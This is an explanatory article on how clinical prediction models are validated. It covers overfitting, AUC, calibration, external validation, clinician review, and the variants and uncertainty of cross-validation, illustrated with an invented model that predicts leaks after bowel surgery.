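# Cross-validation, external validation and clinician review of clinical machine-learning models

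## What it means for a clinical prediction model to generalise

A clinical prediction model is a rule, fitted to patient data, that uses a patient's characteristics to produce a diagnosis or estimate a risk. It may estimate the chance that a disease is already present or the chance of a later event, such as a relapse or a death in hospital. Statisticians have long built these models by regression, and researchers now increasingly use machine learning, in which an algorithm works out the relation between characteristics and outcomes with fewer instructions from the analyst. A model generalises if it works for people whose records were not used to build it. It needs to do so because doctors may use its results to decide whom to scan, treat or send home.

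Many clinical prediction models are developed on small groups of patients, from a few dozen to a few hundred. Their developers usually defend them with some combination of cross-validation, which reuses the original patients for testing; external validation, which tests the finished model on patients from elsewhere; and review by clinicians. A single example makes it easier to see what each check can show.

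### The parts of a model

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a real model that uses demographic, clinical and laboratory data to estimate the risk of a permanent stoma (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties) after surgery for an obstructing colon cancer. The example below is invented and simpler.

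Two days after a bowel operation, a surgical team wants to know which patients will develop a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel. The leak is the outcome. The team pulls the records of a cohort of 100 past patients, 20 of whom had a leak. The candidate predictors in these records are age and the blood levels of C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation, and albumin, a protein that tends to fall in illness.

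The team then runs a training procedure, which means every data-dependent step that leads to a model: filling in albumin where the laboratory lost the sample, deciding which tests to keep, choosing the algorithm's settings, estimating how much weight each predictor gets. Say the procedure drops albumin and returns this:

score = −4 + 0.03 × age + 0.01 × CRP

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

with age in years and CRP in milligrams per litre. That formula is the fitted model. A 70-year-old with a CRP of 150 gets a score of −0.4 and a risk of 40%. A 50-year-old with a CRP of 50 gets a score of −2 and a risk of 12%.

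A good deal of confusion about validation starts with treating the procedure and the fitted model as the same thing. If the team ran the same procedure on 100 other patients from the same hospital, it would get different weights, and perhaps a formula that included albumin and left out CRP. The same distinction applies to a neural network, although the fitted model would be much harder to read than a one-line formula.

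### Overfitting, apparent performance and optimism

Now suppose the team tries to do better by measuring 100 more blood markers in ten patients, five of whom had a leak. Suppose also that the markers are all unrelated to leaks, and that each is high or low in each patient as if by coin toss. The team looks for a marker that is high in the patients with a leak and low in the others.

Across ten patients, a useless marker can show 1,024 equally likely patterns of high and low values. One pattern matches all ten outcomes and ten others match nine, so the marker gets at least nine patients right with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%. If a team tests 100 such markers, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − (1 − 11/1,024)^100, or about 66%. A marker that was right in nine patients has an accuracy of 90% in the cohort, but it will be right in only about half of the next thousand patients.

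The 90% is the rule's apparent performance, which is its performance on the same patients it was fitted to. Optimism is the amount by which reported performance exceeds performance in new patients from the same population, here 40 percentage points. It results from overfitting, which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes as fitting "unimportant idiosyncrasies" of the data, to the point that the model does poorly on new data.

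Real cases are usually milder. CRP carries information about leaks, and a model that includes it picks up the real relation along with some chance patterns in the particular 100 patients. These chance patterns have more influence when the modelling is too complex for the amount of data. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual causes as too many candidate predictors, selection of predictors by statistical significance, or a very flexible algorithm such as a neural network. As the cohort grows, the chance patterns average out and the optimism shrinks.

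A model can also be too simple. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) call this underfitting and point out that it lowers performance without making the reported figure too optimistic, because the model also does badly on the cohort used to develop it.

Optimism is hard to measure directly because nobody can observe a model's performance in all future patients. Investigators with a large database can approximate that measurement. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* split a database into many small datasets, fitted a model to one, and calculated the difference between its performance on that dataset and on all the others pooled together. A team with only one small cohort has to use internal validation, which estimates optimism from the same patients used to build the model.

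### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

So far, "performance" has meant accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly. If a model predicts risks, computing its accuracy requires a threshold. Suppose the team calls every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more "high risk". Of its 100 patients, 25 are high risk, and 15 of those had a leak. Of the other 75, 5 had a leak. The model classified 15 + 70 = 85 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 85%.

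Accuracy can make a model seem better than it is. If 20 of 100 patients have a leak, labelling every patient low risk, without using any blood tests, is correct for 80 of them. If only 5 have a leak, the same rule is 95% accurate. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed leak and an unnecessary scan, which surgeons would not.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients who had a leak have predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three who did not have predicted risks of 30%, 12% and 5%. Pairing each patient who had a leak with each who did not gives six pairs. The model ranks all of them correctly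 except the pair with risks of 15% and 30%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The ROC curve plots the share of patients with the outcome that the model flags against the share of patients without it that the model flags, at every possible threshold, so calculating the AUC doesn't require choosing one. Some papers call the AUC the AUROC or c statistic.

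The AUC depends only on the ranks of the predicted risks, not on their size. If all five predicted risks were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a surgeon who orders a scan whenever the risk exceeds 10% would scan nobody.

Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the outcome. Among 50 patients with a predicted risk of about 20%, about 10 should have a leak; if only 5 do, the predicted risk for that group is twice the observed risk. Predicted risks may be too high or too low across the board, or they may be too spread out, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Overfitting typically causes the second problem, which statisticians detect by fitting a new regression of the observed outcomes on the model's score. The slope of this regression, called the calibration slope, is ideally 1, and a slope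 below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no overall shift, 73% of patients with a predicted risk of 88% have the outcome, as do 27% of those with a predicted risk of 12%.

### Three questions inside one word

A claim that a model generalises can mean that it predicts well for new patients at the same hospital, that it predicts well for patients at another hospital or in another year, or that it does good once doctors use it. Evidence for one of these claims is fairly weak evidence for the others.

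A model is reproducible if it predicts accurately for patients "not included in the development of the system but from the same population", a definition by Justice and colleagues that appears in *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers*. For example, a reproducible model would perform as well as it did on paper for the next hundred bowel operations at the hospital that supplied the cohort, with the same surgeons, laboratory and kind of patient. Optimism is the main threat to reproducibility. Internal validation assesses reproducibility using only the cohort, or the population it came from. Cross-validation, one such method, divides the cohort into parts and tests on each part a model fitted to the rest. Done properly, it repeats the whole training procedure each time, so it shows how well that procedure works with about that many patients.

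A model may perform differently at another hospital because the case mix, the distribution of patient characteristics and outcomes, may differ. For example, the other hospital may have more emergencies or older patients. Its laboratory may also use a different CRP assay, and its surgeons may define a leak differently. Even at the original hospital, patients and treatments change over the years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) treats such variation as normal. Transportability is a model's ability to maintain its performance in a population that differs from the one it was developed in. External validation tests this by applying the unchanged fitted model to patients from another place, period or setting.

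Even careful internal validation cannot show whether a model will generalise to another hospital. Fitting almost guarantees that a model is calibrated on average in its development cohort, meaning that the average predicted risk matches the observed frequency. But a model developed where 20% of patients have a leak may give risks that are far too high where 8% do, and resampling the first hospital's patients will not reveal this. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes internal validation as necessary but not sufficient for safe clinical use.

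Researchers use these terms differently. Efthimiou and colleagues use "generalisability" to cover both reproducibility and transportability. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, treat generalisability and transportability as separate. In their example, a team develops a heart disease model on adults in Manchester hospitals. Applying it across all UK hospitals tests its generalisability, since these include the Manchester hospitals, and applying it in general practice tests its transportability. Under the definitions used here, both test transportability. Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal or external validation. Efthimiou and colleagues class a test on later patients from the same dataset as internal, while de Hond and colleagues class a test on later patients at the same hospital as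 external. Knowing which patients a model was tested on is therefore more useful than knowing which label the test was given.

"Validated" is even more misleading, because it suggests that a model has passed. Collins and colleagues object to the term for this reason, since validation is a test and a model can do badly on it.

An accurate model may still not be useful in care. It may predict a leak that the surgeon already suspected, or predict it too late for anyone to act. Van Calster and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper that there is no AUC above which a model becomes useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of its errors. A surgeon who scans everyone with a predicted risk above 10% accepts up to nine needless scans for each leak found, and whether that is acceptable is a medical judgement. *Prognosis and prognostic research* (Moons, Altman and colleagues, 2009) therefore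 adds an impact study after validation to compare care with the model against usual care, preferably in a randomised trial.

Using a model can harm patients even when its predictions are accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, in which doctors' use of a model leaves patients worse off but the model keeps its discrimination or calibration. For example, a model might mark certain patients as unlikely to survive an operation. If surgeons then decline to operate and the patients die, the model's predictions appear correct.

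Clinician review mostly addresses this last question, but answers only part of it. Clinicians examine a model's inputs, labels, predictions or explanations and judge whether they make sense. *Prognostic models* (1995), a commentary in the BMJ, lists four things doctors need from a model: clinical credibility, accuracy, generality and effectiveness. Clinician review most directly assesses credibility. For example, a surgeon can see at once that a blood test result arrives too late to be useful, or that the model omits something every surgeon would ask about. Finding out whether patients fare better requires a trial. Doctors' trust in a model also doesn't depend very closely on its accuracy. Moons and colleagues observe that doctors widely use some models with only moderate discrimination, and suggest that one reason is that the models look right to them.

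### The usual claim of robustness

Papers on small cohorts tend to present the evidence for a model in one sentence, as in this invented but typical example: "Our model was robust, with an AUC of 0.91 in five-fold cross-validation on 120 patients and 0.86 in 45 patients from a second hospital, and two senior surgeons found its explanations plausible." Published guidance encourages the same kinds of evidence. *Robust radiomics* (Avanzo, Soda and colleagues, 2026) gathers recommendations for radiomics, a field that predicts diagnoses and outcomes from numerical features of medical images. The recommendations include k-fold or nested cross-validation, testing on data from other hospitals, and an argument that the model is biologically plausible.

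Many papers test a model only within the dataset used to develop it. This was true of most of the studies in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of models for type 2 diabetes. When a study does use a second cohort, it is often one chosen because a colleague could supply the data. The clinicians who review a model are sometimes members of the team that built it.

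The invented sentence uses three pieces of evidence to support the word "robust", but each concerns something different. The 0.91 applies to patients like the original 120, the 0.86 applies to one other hospital over one period, and the surgeons' opinion is about the explanations. The sentence also omits calibration. The following sections examine how much each piece of evidence can support, starting with the cross-validated score.

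## How k-fold cross-validation arrives at its estimate

When a paper reports an AUC of 0.91 in five-fold cross-validation, the figure summarizes tests of five different fitted models. For example, the surgical team could apply the method to its 100 bowel operations, 20 of which led to a leak, measuring accuracy instead of AUC to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The procedure step by step

1. The team shuffles the 100 patients and deals them into k parts of equal size, called folds. With k = 5, each fold has 20 patients.
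2. It sets fold 1 aside and runs the whole training procedure on the other 80 patients.
3. It uses the resulting model to predict "leak" or "no leak" for the 20 patients in fold 1, and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds, starting the training procedure afresh each time.
5. It averages the five results.
6. It runs the training procedure once more, on all 100 patients, to get the model that the surgeons will use.

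Suppose the five models classify 17, 14, 16, 18 and 15 of their 20 patients correctly. Their accuracies are 85%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 75%, which average 80%. The pooled accuracy is also 80%, since 80 of the 100 predictions were right. Each patient's outcome is predicted once, by a model fitted without that patient's record. If the model from step 6 classifies 88 of the same 100 patients correctly, its apparent performance is 88%, and the gap of eight percentage points is an estimate of its optimism.

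Cross-validation doesn't cure the weakness of accuracy as a measure: 80% is also what the team would get by labelling every patient low risk.

The team never tests the model from step 6. It can't do so with these patients, because it used all of them to fit that model, and it discards the five models it tested. Reporting 80% as the final model's accuracy therefore assumes that a model fitted to 100 patients performs much like models fitted to 80 of them. That is usually reasonable if the team repeats every data-dependent step inside the loop. If it chose its predictors beforehand using all 100 patients, information about the held-out patients would reach the models before testing. This is called leakage, and it can make the estimated accuracy far too high.

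### Origins and use

The idea of testing a prediction rule on data not used to build it is older than its name. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) mentions a 1931 study that randomly divided its sample in two to see how much a regression deteriorated on the other part. A single split is wasteful when data are scarce, because the patients set aside for testing contribute nothing to the model. By 1968 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey had described an alternative that, they wrote, "squeezes the data almost dry": leaving out one case, fitting the model to the rest, testing it on the omitted case, and repeating this for every case.

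Stone used the same device both to choose a prediction rule and to assess it. Assessing a rule chosen this way requires a second layer of omission inside the first, an early form of what is now called nested cross-validation. He preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought "has a ring of excessive confidence about it".

The American statistician Seymour Geisser arrived at the method independently. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), he argued that statisticians spent too much effort on parameters, such as the weights in a regression, and should instead make statements about observable quantities. Stone's version omits one case at a time. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, credit the k-fold version to another 1975 paper by Geisser.

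Most machine-learning courses now cover cross-validation, but according to Eve and colleagues, reviews of healthcare research recorded it in under 14% of 10,963 studies. The figure comes from *Systematic Reviews of Machine Learning in Healthcare* by Kolasa, Admassu and colleagues (2023), who gathered 220 systematic reviews. They counted 1,325 studies with k-fold cross-validation and 205 with the leave-one-out version, together 13.96% of the total, and 4,992 with internal validation of any kind.

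The 14% is best read as a minimum, because Kolasa and colleagues relied on what each review reported about its studies, and a review may omit how a study tested its model. Some percentages in their preprint don't match its counts, so the counts are safer to use. Their search ended in March 2023.

### Stratified, repeated, leave-one-out and Monte Carlo versions

Shuffling can distribute the outcome unevenly across folds. In a cohort with 20 leaks, a random fold of 20 patients has about a 5% chance of containing one leak or none. Such a fold is nearly useless for judging how well a model detects leaks. Stratified cross-validation assigns patients with and without the outcome to folds separately, so that each fold has 4 patients with a leak and 16 without.

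The result also depends on the shuffle. Another shuffle of the same patients might give 77% or 82%. Repeated cross-validation runs the procedure several times with new folds and averages the results.

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k to its maximum, the number of patients. With 100 patients, the team fits 100 models, each to 99 patients, and tests each model on the patient left out. There is only one way to leave out each patient once, so the result doesn't depend on how the patients are shuffled, though it can still vary if the training procedure involves randomness.

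Monte Carlo cross-validation uses repeated random splits instead of folds. From a cohort of 100 patients, for example, the team draws a random test set of 20, fits a model to the other 80, and then draws again from the full cohort. Eve and colleagues trace the method to Picard and Cook's *Cross-validation of regression models* (1984). Its advantage is that the analyst can stop after any number of splits, whereas in k-fold cross-validation the size of the test set fixes the number of models in each run.

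| Version, with 100 patients | Patients used to fit each model | Models fitted | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold | 80 | 5 | 1 |
| Five-fold, repeated 10 times | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo, 50 splits | 80 | 50 | 10 on average, but uneven |

Monte Carlo splits test some patients more often than others. After ten random splits of this kind, about 11 of the 100 patients will never have been in a test set, while others will have been in four or five. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove that this unevenness makes the estimate more variable than one from k-fold cross-validation with training sets of the same size. If the variation comes almost entirely from which patients the team tests, their formula gives five Monte Carlo splits a variance 80% higher than that of five-fold cross-validation, which also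 fits five models. With 50 splits, the variance is 8% higher.

If some patients have more than one row in the dataset, such as two scans of the same person, none of these versions helps unless all of a patient's rows are in the same fold.

### One AUC from several models

Averaging accuracy across the five equal folds gives the same result as calculating it from all 100 predictions together. The choice of method can affect the AUC, because the AUC is calculated by comparing patients with one another.

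One option is to calculate an AUC within each fold and average the five, so that each comparison is between two predictions from the same model. This leaves few comparisons. The cohort's 20 patients with a leak and 80 without form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. A stratified fold contains 4 × 16 = 64 of them, so five folds cover 320, or a fifth. Ten folds cover 160, and leave-one-out covers none, since a fold of one patient contains no pair.

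The other option is to pool the predictions from all folds and calculate one AUC. This uses all 1,600 pairs, but most of them compare predictions from two different models. Suppose one model predicts a risk of 30% for its held-out patient with a leak and 20% for its patient without one. A second model, which predicts lower risks throughout, gives 15% and 10%. Both models rank their own patients perfectly, so the average AUC is 1. In the pooled data, the patient with a leak at 15% ranks below the patient without one at 20%, and the AUC drops to 0.75.

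In leave-one-out cross-validation, pooling causes a more systematic error. If the team leaves out a patient who had a leak, 19 of the remaining 99 patients had one, or 19.2%. If it leaves out a patient without a leak, the share is 20 of 99, or 20.2%. If the predictors are useless and the model predicts the average risk in its training set, every patient with a leak gets a prediction of 19.2% and every patient without one gets 20.2%. The pooled AUC is then 0, the worst possible value, although the model should score 0.5.

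*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) measured this effect on random data. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights had an average AUC of 0.23. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and were less inclined to predict the training average, had an average AUC of 0.48. On 49 public datasets, the logistic models had a median AUC of 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 after a correction that removes from each training set one randomly chosen patient whose outcome is the opposite of the held-out patient's. The bias was much smaller in the published clinical analyses that the paper repeated. For a model of immune side effects in patients with melanoma, the correction raised the AUC from 0.817 to 0.833. The bias is smallest for strong models because their predictions differ most from the training average.

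Exact stratification also removes this bias. In the team's five stratified folds, every training set has 16 leaks among 80 patients, so the average risk is always 20%. The models may still differ in other ways, so their pooled predictions are not fully comparable.

*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) favours leave-pair-out cross-validation, which avoids both problems. This method holds out one patient with the outcome and one without, fits a model to the rest, and checks whether the model ranks the two correctly. It does this for every such pair and never compares predictions from different models, but it requires fitting 1,600 models for this cohort. A variant that O'Connell and Speiser call paired k-fold needs only 25 models. It divides the patients with leaks and those without into five folds each, then holds out every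 combination of one fold from each group, which still covers all 1,600 pairs. A paper that reports a cross-validated AUC should state how it combined the folds, because the same predictions can give different values.

### The error of this model and the average error of the procedure

The five tested models differ from one another and from the final one, so it is not obvious whose performance the 80% describes. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, separate two candidates. Let X stand for the predictors and Y for the outcomes in the cohort, and let f be the model that the training procedure returns when fitted to them. A loss function scores each prediction; for accuracy, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then

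Err_XY = E[ loss(f(X_new), Y_new) | X, Y ]

Err = E[ Err_XY ]

In the first line, E averages over new patients from the same population while the cohort, and so the model, stays the same. Err_XY is the error of the fitted model that the team actually has. In the second line, E averages over all the cohorts of the same size that the team might have drawn. Err is the average error of the training procedure. Cross-validation computes

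estimate = (1/n) × (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n)

where n is the number of patients and e_i is the loss for patient i under the model fitted without that patient's fold. Here the estimate is 20/100, an error of 20%.

If a thousand hospitals treated the same kind of patients and each supplied 100 records, the same procedure would produce a thousand fitted models. Their true error rates might range from 17% to 26%, with an average of 20%, which is Err. If the team had an unlucky cohort, its model might have an Err_XY of 25%. Surgeons care about the 25%, while a researcher comparing two algorithms cares more about the 20%.

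Bates and colleagues prove that, in one standard setting, cross-validation can't reveal the bad luck, even though it uses the team's own patients. The setting is ordinary least squares, which fits a linear formula to a continuous outcome by minimising the squared errors. They assume that the linear formula is correct, that the noise around it is normally distributed with the same spread for everyone, and that the loss is the squared error.

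If we add 2 × age to every patient's outcome, least squares fitted to any part of the cohort will raise its weight for age by exactly 2. Each prediction then rises by as much as the outcome, so every held-out error stays the same. This holds for any linear combination of the predictors, so the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the part of the outcomes that the linear formula fitted to the full cohort leaves unexplained. The true error of the final model depends only on how far its weights are from the correct ones. Under the stated assumptions, the fitted weights and the residuals are statistically independent given the predictor values, by a classical theorem. The cross-validation estimate and the true error of the final model are therefore independent too.

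As a result, if two teams have patients with identical predictor values but separately drawn outcomes, each team could judge its own fitted model just as well with the other team's cross-validation result as with its own.

The estimate is still useful, because Err_XY varies around Err and cross-validation does track Err. In large samples, the expected squared distance between the estimate and each target is roughly

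for Err: bias² + variance of the estimate

for Err_XY: bias² + variance of the estimate + variance of Err_XY

The extra term reflects chance variation in which patients the cohort happens to include. Bates and colleagues show that it matters when the number of predictors is a substantial fraction of the number of patients, as in their simulation with 20 predictors and 100 observations. With a few predictors and a very large cohort, the fitted models hardly differ from cohort to cohort, so the term matters little in practice.

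The proof doesn't cover most clinical prediction models. A leak is a yes-or-no outcome, and logistic regression, neural networks and procedures that select predictors all lack the property the proof requires. The evidence for these methods is empirical. Bates and colleagues cite earlier observations that cross-validation estimates are only weakly related to the error of the specific model, which falls short of the complete independence in the theorem.

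In *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) say that cross-validation generally evaluates a "modeling strategy", and they try to estimate more closely how one particular model performs. They fit a model to one part of the data, test it on the rest, and adjust the result towards the average from many other random splits. The adjustment is stronger when the single test is noisy or when models from different splits perform similarly. In an example predicting bicycle rentals, with 80 records for fitting and 220 for testing, the typical mistake in the estimated error fell from about 2,050 to 1,925, while the true error was 17,665. The gain is modest and applies to a model fitted to part of the data, so a team that refits on all the data again has an untested model.

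### Why the estimate is slightly pessimistic

Err refers to models fitted to all n patients, but cross-validation tests models fitted to only (k − 1)/k of them, or 80% with five folds. Most training procedures produce better models from more data, so the tested models are on average a little worse than the final one. Correctly run cross-validation therefore slightly overstates the error. Stone noted this "conservatism" for leave-one-out, where each model is fitted to all but one case, and considered it a small drawback worth accepting.

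For least squares the size of the effect can be worked out. With p normally distributed predictors and no intercept, an expression that Bates and colleagues give for the average squared error simplifies to

Err = σ² × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

where σ² is the error that would remain if the weights were exactly right. With 20 predictors, Err is 1.253σ² for 100 patients and 1.339σ² for 80. Five-fold cross-validation therefore overstates the error by 6.8% on average. Ten-fold, which fits each model to 90 patients, overstates it by 2.9%, and leave-one-out by 0.3%. With 5 predictors instead of 20, the figure for five-fold is only 1.4%.

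Cross-validation's pessimistic bias is greatest when there are few patients relative to predictors, as is common in small clinical studies. The bias can follow a different pattern when a procedure selects a few useful predictors from many, because 80 patients may be too few to find predictors that 100 would reveal. The bias is often smaller than the random error of the estimate. It also does little to offset leakage or selective reporting, which make performance look better than it is, often by a larger amount.

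### Choosing k

Using more folds makes the estimate less pessimistic but takes more computing. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it also makes the estimate more variable. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) described cross-validation as nearly unbiased but often highly variable, and proposed methods based on the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the cohort with replacement. Kohavi (1995) had recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation, which became a common default.

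Critics of leave-one-out usually object that its training sets overlap almost entirely. With 100 patients, any two training sets share 98 of their 99 patients, compared with 60 of 80 in five-fold cross-validation. The models are therefore nearly identical and their errors are correlated, so averaging the errors supposedly removes little of the noise. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (October 2026) still warn in their tutorial *Model validation in machine learning* that leave-one-out can have high variance because its predictions are strongly coupled.

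A month later O'Connell and Speiser called the argument from overlap misleading. Instead of comparing training sets, they follow each patient, who affects the estimate in two ways: through the test of that patient's own prediction, and through the models that the patient's record helps to fit. In five-fold cross-validation each patient supplies 1 of the 100 tests and 4 of the 400 places in the training sets. In leave-one-out each supplies 1 of 100 tests and 99 of 9,900 places. Both shares are 1/100 in both cases, and they are 1/n for every k. The main part of the variance is then

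(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ) / n

where σ_V² measures how much patients differ in their effect as test cases, σ_T² how much they differ in their effect on the fitted models, and γ how far the two effects go together. The number of folds doesn't appear. More overlap does make the errors in different folds more alike, but the total contribution of this likeness to the variance is the same for every k.

This holds at first order, that is, for the part of the variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It requires the effects of single patients to outweigh the joint effects of several, and to stabilize as training sets grow. The training procedure must also depend only on the patients in its training set, which rules out, for example, a penalty based on the size of the full cohort.

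The remaining terms usually shrink faster, so they matter most in small cohorts. For measures that average over patients, such as squared error, using more folds tends to reduce these terms. In this closer approximation, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme, provided that larger training sets don't themselves make the estimate more variable. O'Connell and Speiser checked their formulas by simulation, using a simple smoothing method, two predictors and 250 to 1,000 observations. With 250 observations, the variance of the squared error fell steadily from two-fold through five-fold and ten-fold to leave-one-out.

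If the analyst calculates the AUC within each fold and averages the results, using more folds leaves fewer pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without to compare in each fold. This makes the estimate noisier, especially when the outcome is rare. In the same simulations, five-fold cross-validation gave a less variable AUC than ten-fold at every sample size.

It is unclear how far this applies to a typical small clinical study. Selecting five markers out of a thousand in 60 patients may well violate the main condition, because the data from a handful of patients can jointly determine which markers enter the model. Even in the well-behaved simulations, the first-order formula alone differed from the measured variance by up to 23%. The new theory removes the general objection to leave-one-out, but it doesn't show that the choice of k is irrelevant in a cohort of 60.

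If the surgical team measures accuracy or squared error, stratified ten-fold cross-validation remains a sensible choice, and leave-one-out is a good alternative if the team can fit the model 100 times. For the AUC, five stratified folds or the paired version would be better. With 20 leaks, the team can use at most 20 folds if each fold is to contain a leak.

Repetition is a separate decision. Eve and colleagues recommend many random splits. In their experiments on real data, 20 Monte Carlo splits reduced the noise from testing as much as enlarging a single test set by a factor of up to about 11. That comparison is with one split, however, and k-fold cross-validation already secures much of the gain by testing everyone once. For R repetitions of k-fold, O'Connell and Speiser give the variance as

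variance from drawing the cohort + (variance from dealing the folds / R)

Repeating cross-validation ten times cuts the second term to a tenth. Reshuffling the patients does not change the first term, because that term comes from which 100 patients are in the dataset.

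## How uncertain the estimate is in a small cohort

Suppose the surgical team had tested one finished model on 100 new patients and found that it classified 80 of them correctly. The team would still not know the model's accuracy very precisely, because another 100 patients might have included a few more hard cases or a few more easy ones. Counting correct predictions is like counting heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The number of heads follows the binomial distribution, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

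√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

or four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 72% to 88%. With 400 patients the interval would be 76% to 84%. Halving the error takes four times as many patients.

Measures that depend on the patients with the outcome are even less certain. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome that the model detects. If the model flags 14 of the 20 patients with a leak, its sensitivity is 70%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points and an interval from about 50% to 90%. For an AUC of 0.80 with 20 patients with a leak and 80 without, a widely used approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives a standard error of 0.06 and an interval from 0.68 to 0.92.

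All of this uncertainty comes from testing alone. Cross-validation also involves fitting models, which differ with the patients they are fitted to.

### Measured errors at about 100 patients

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on independent data. Its results for models that classified brain images came from an earlier experiment that repeatedly split the data and set part of it aside as an independent test. Cross-validated accuracy was at least 10 points too high in about one case in 20, and at least 10 points too low in about one in 20.

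The true accuracy of a brain-imaging model is unknown, so he also ran a simulation in which he could measure it almost exactly. He generated two groups of artificial patients, set the distance between them so that a linear classifier would be right 75% of the time, and tested each classifier on 10,000 new cases. With 100 patients, the errors in the accuracy estimates were about as large as with the brain images. The binomial distribution alone gives errors of about 7 points either way over the same range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Training variation accounts for some of the difference. In the brain-imaging data, several scans may come from one person, which also contributes.

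Algorithms have improved since these 2017 results, but a better algorithm does little to reduce the binomial part of the uncertainty, which depends only on the accuracy and the number of patients. Small samples were also the norm, with a median size of 89 across the 642 brain-imaging studies that Varoquaux gathered.

### Why the spread across folds understates the error

Many papers estimate the uncertainty of a cross-validated result from how much the folds differ. The team's five folds had accuracies of 85%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 75%. Their standard deviation is 7.9 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 3.5 points. That is smaller than the four points from the binomial formula, which does not account for variation from training.

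The division by √5 would be correct if the five results were independent. They are not, because any two of the models share most of their training patients, and the patients who test one model help to fit the others. If the cohort happens to show an unusually clean relation between CRP and leaks, all five models benefit together. The variance of an average of K such results is

variance = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × τ

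Here σ² is the variance of the accuracy in one fold, or how much it would vary if the team repeated the study with new patients. The covariance between the accuracies in two folds, τ, measures how much they rise and fall together. If τ is zero, the formula reduces to σ²/K.

The usual calculation omits the second term. It also underestimates σ², because results that move together lie closer to one another than independent results would. The variance observed across folds is, on average, σ² − τ, so the usual figure averages (σ² − τ)/K, which is smaller than the true variance by exactly τ. Adding folds doesn't reduce this shortfall unless it also reduces τ.

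Correcting for τ requires measuring it, and a single run of cross-validation doesn't contain enough information to do that. The team's five accuracies have a variance of 62.5. This is compatible with σ² = 62.5 and no correlation, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points, but equally compatible with σ² = 78 and a correlation of 0.2, which gives 5.3 points. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator calculated from one run of k-fold cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of the data. Any standard error for a cross-validated result therefore depends on an extra assumption or a change to the procedure.

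### Intervals that allow for the dependence

Confidence intervals from cross-validation can be much too narrow when there are many more predictors than patients. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 patients with 1,000 predictors, only four of which were related to the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights and sets many of them to zero, and ran ten-fold cross-validation. The usual 90% confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring that down to 10%.

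Their remedy estimates the error of cross-validation by checking it against patients it has not used:

1. Set one fold aside and run a complete cross-validation on the others.
2. Fit a model to all of those other folds and test it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results.
4. Subtract the part of that squared difference that comes from testing on so few patients. This part is easy to estimate, since the patients in the fold are independent tests of one model.
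5. Repeat with each fold in turn and with many random divisions of the cohort, and average.

The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, and its square root replaces the usual standard error. Bates and colleagues call the scheme nested cross-validation, a name that more often refers to repeating selection and tuning inside each training part. In many of their simulated examples, the new intervals had roughly the nominal coverage. The scheme takes a lot of computing time because every random division requires fitting dozens of models.

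In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved that the simple interval from a single run becomes exact as the cohort grows, provided that the algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one training patient hardly changes its errors. Stability is doubtful when a team is choosing among a thousand markers in 60 patients. Their interval covers the average error of the k models that cross-validation tested, whereas Bates and colleagues aim to cover the error expected from a model fitted to the whole cohort.

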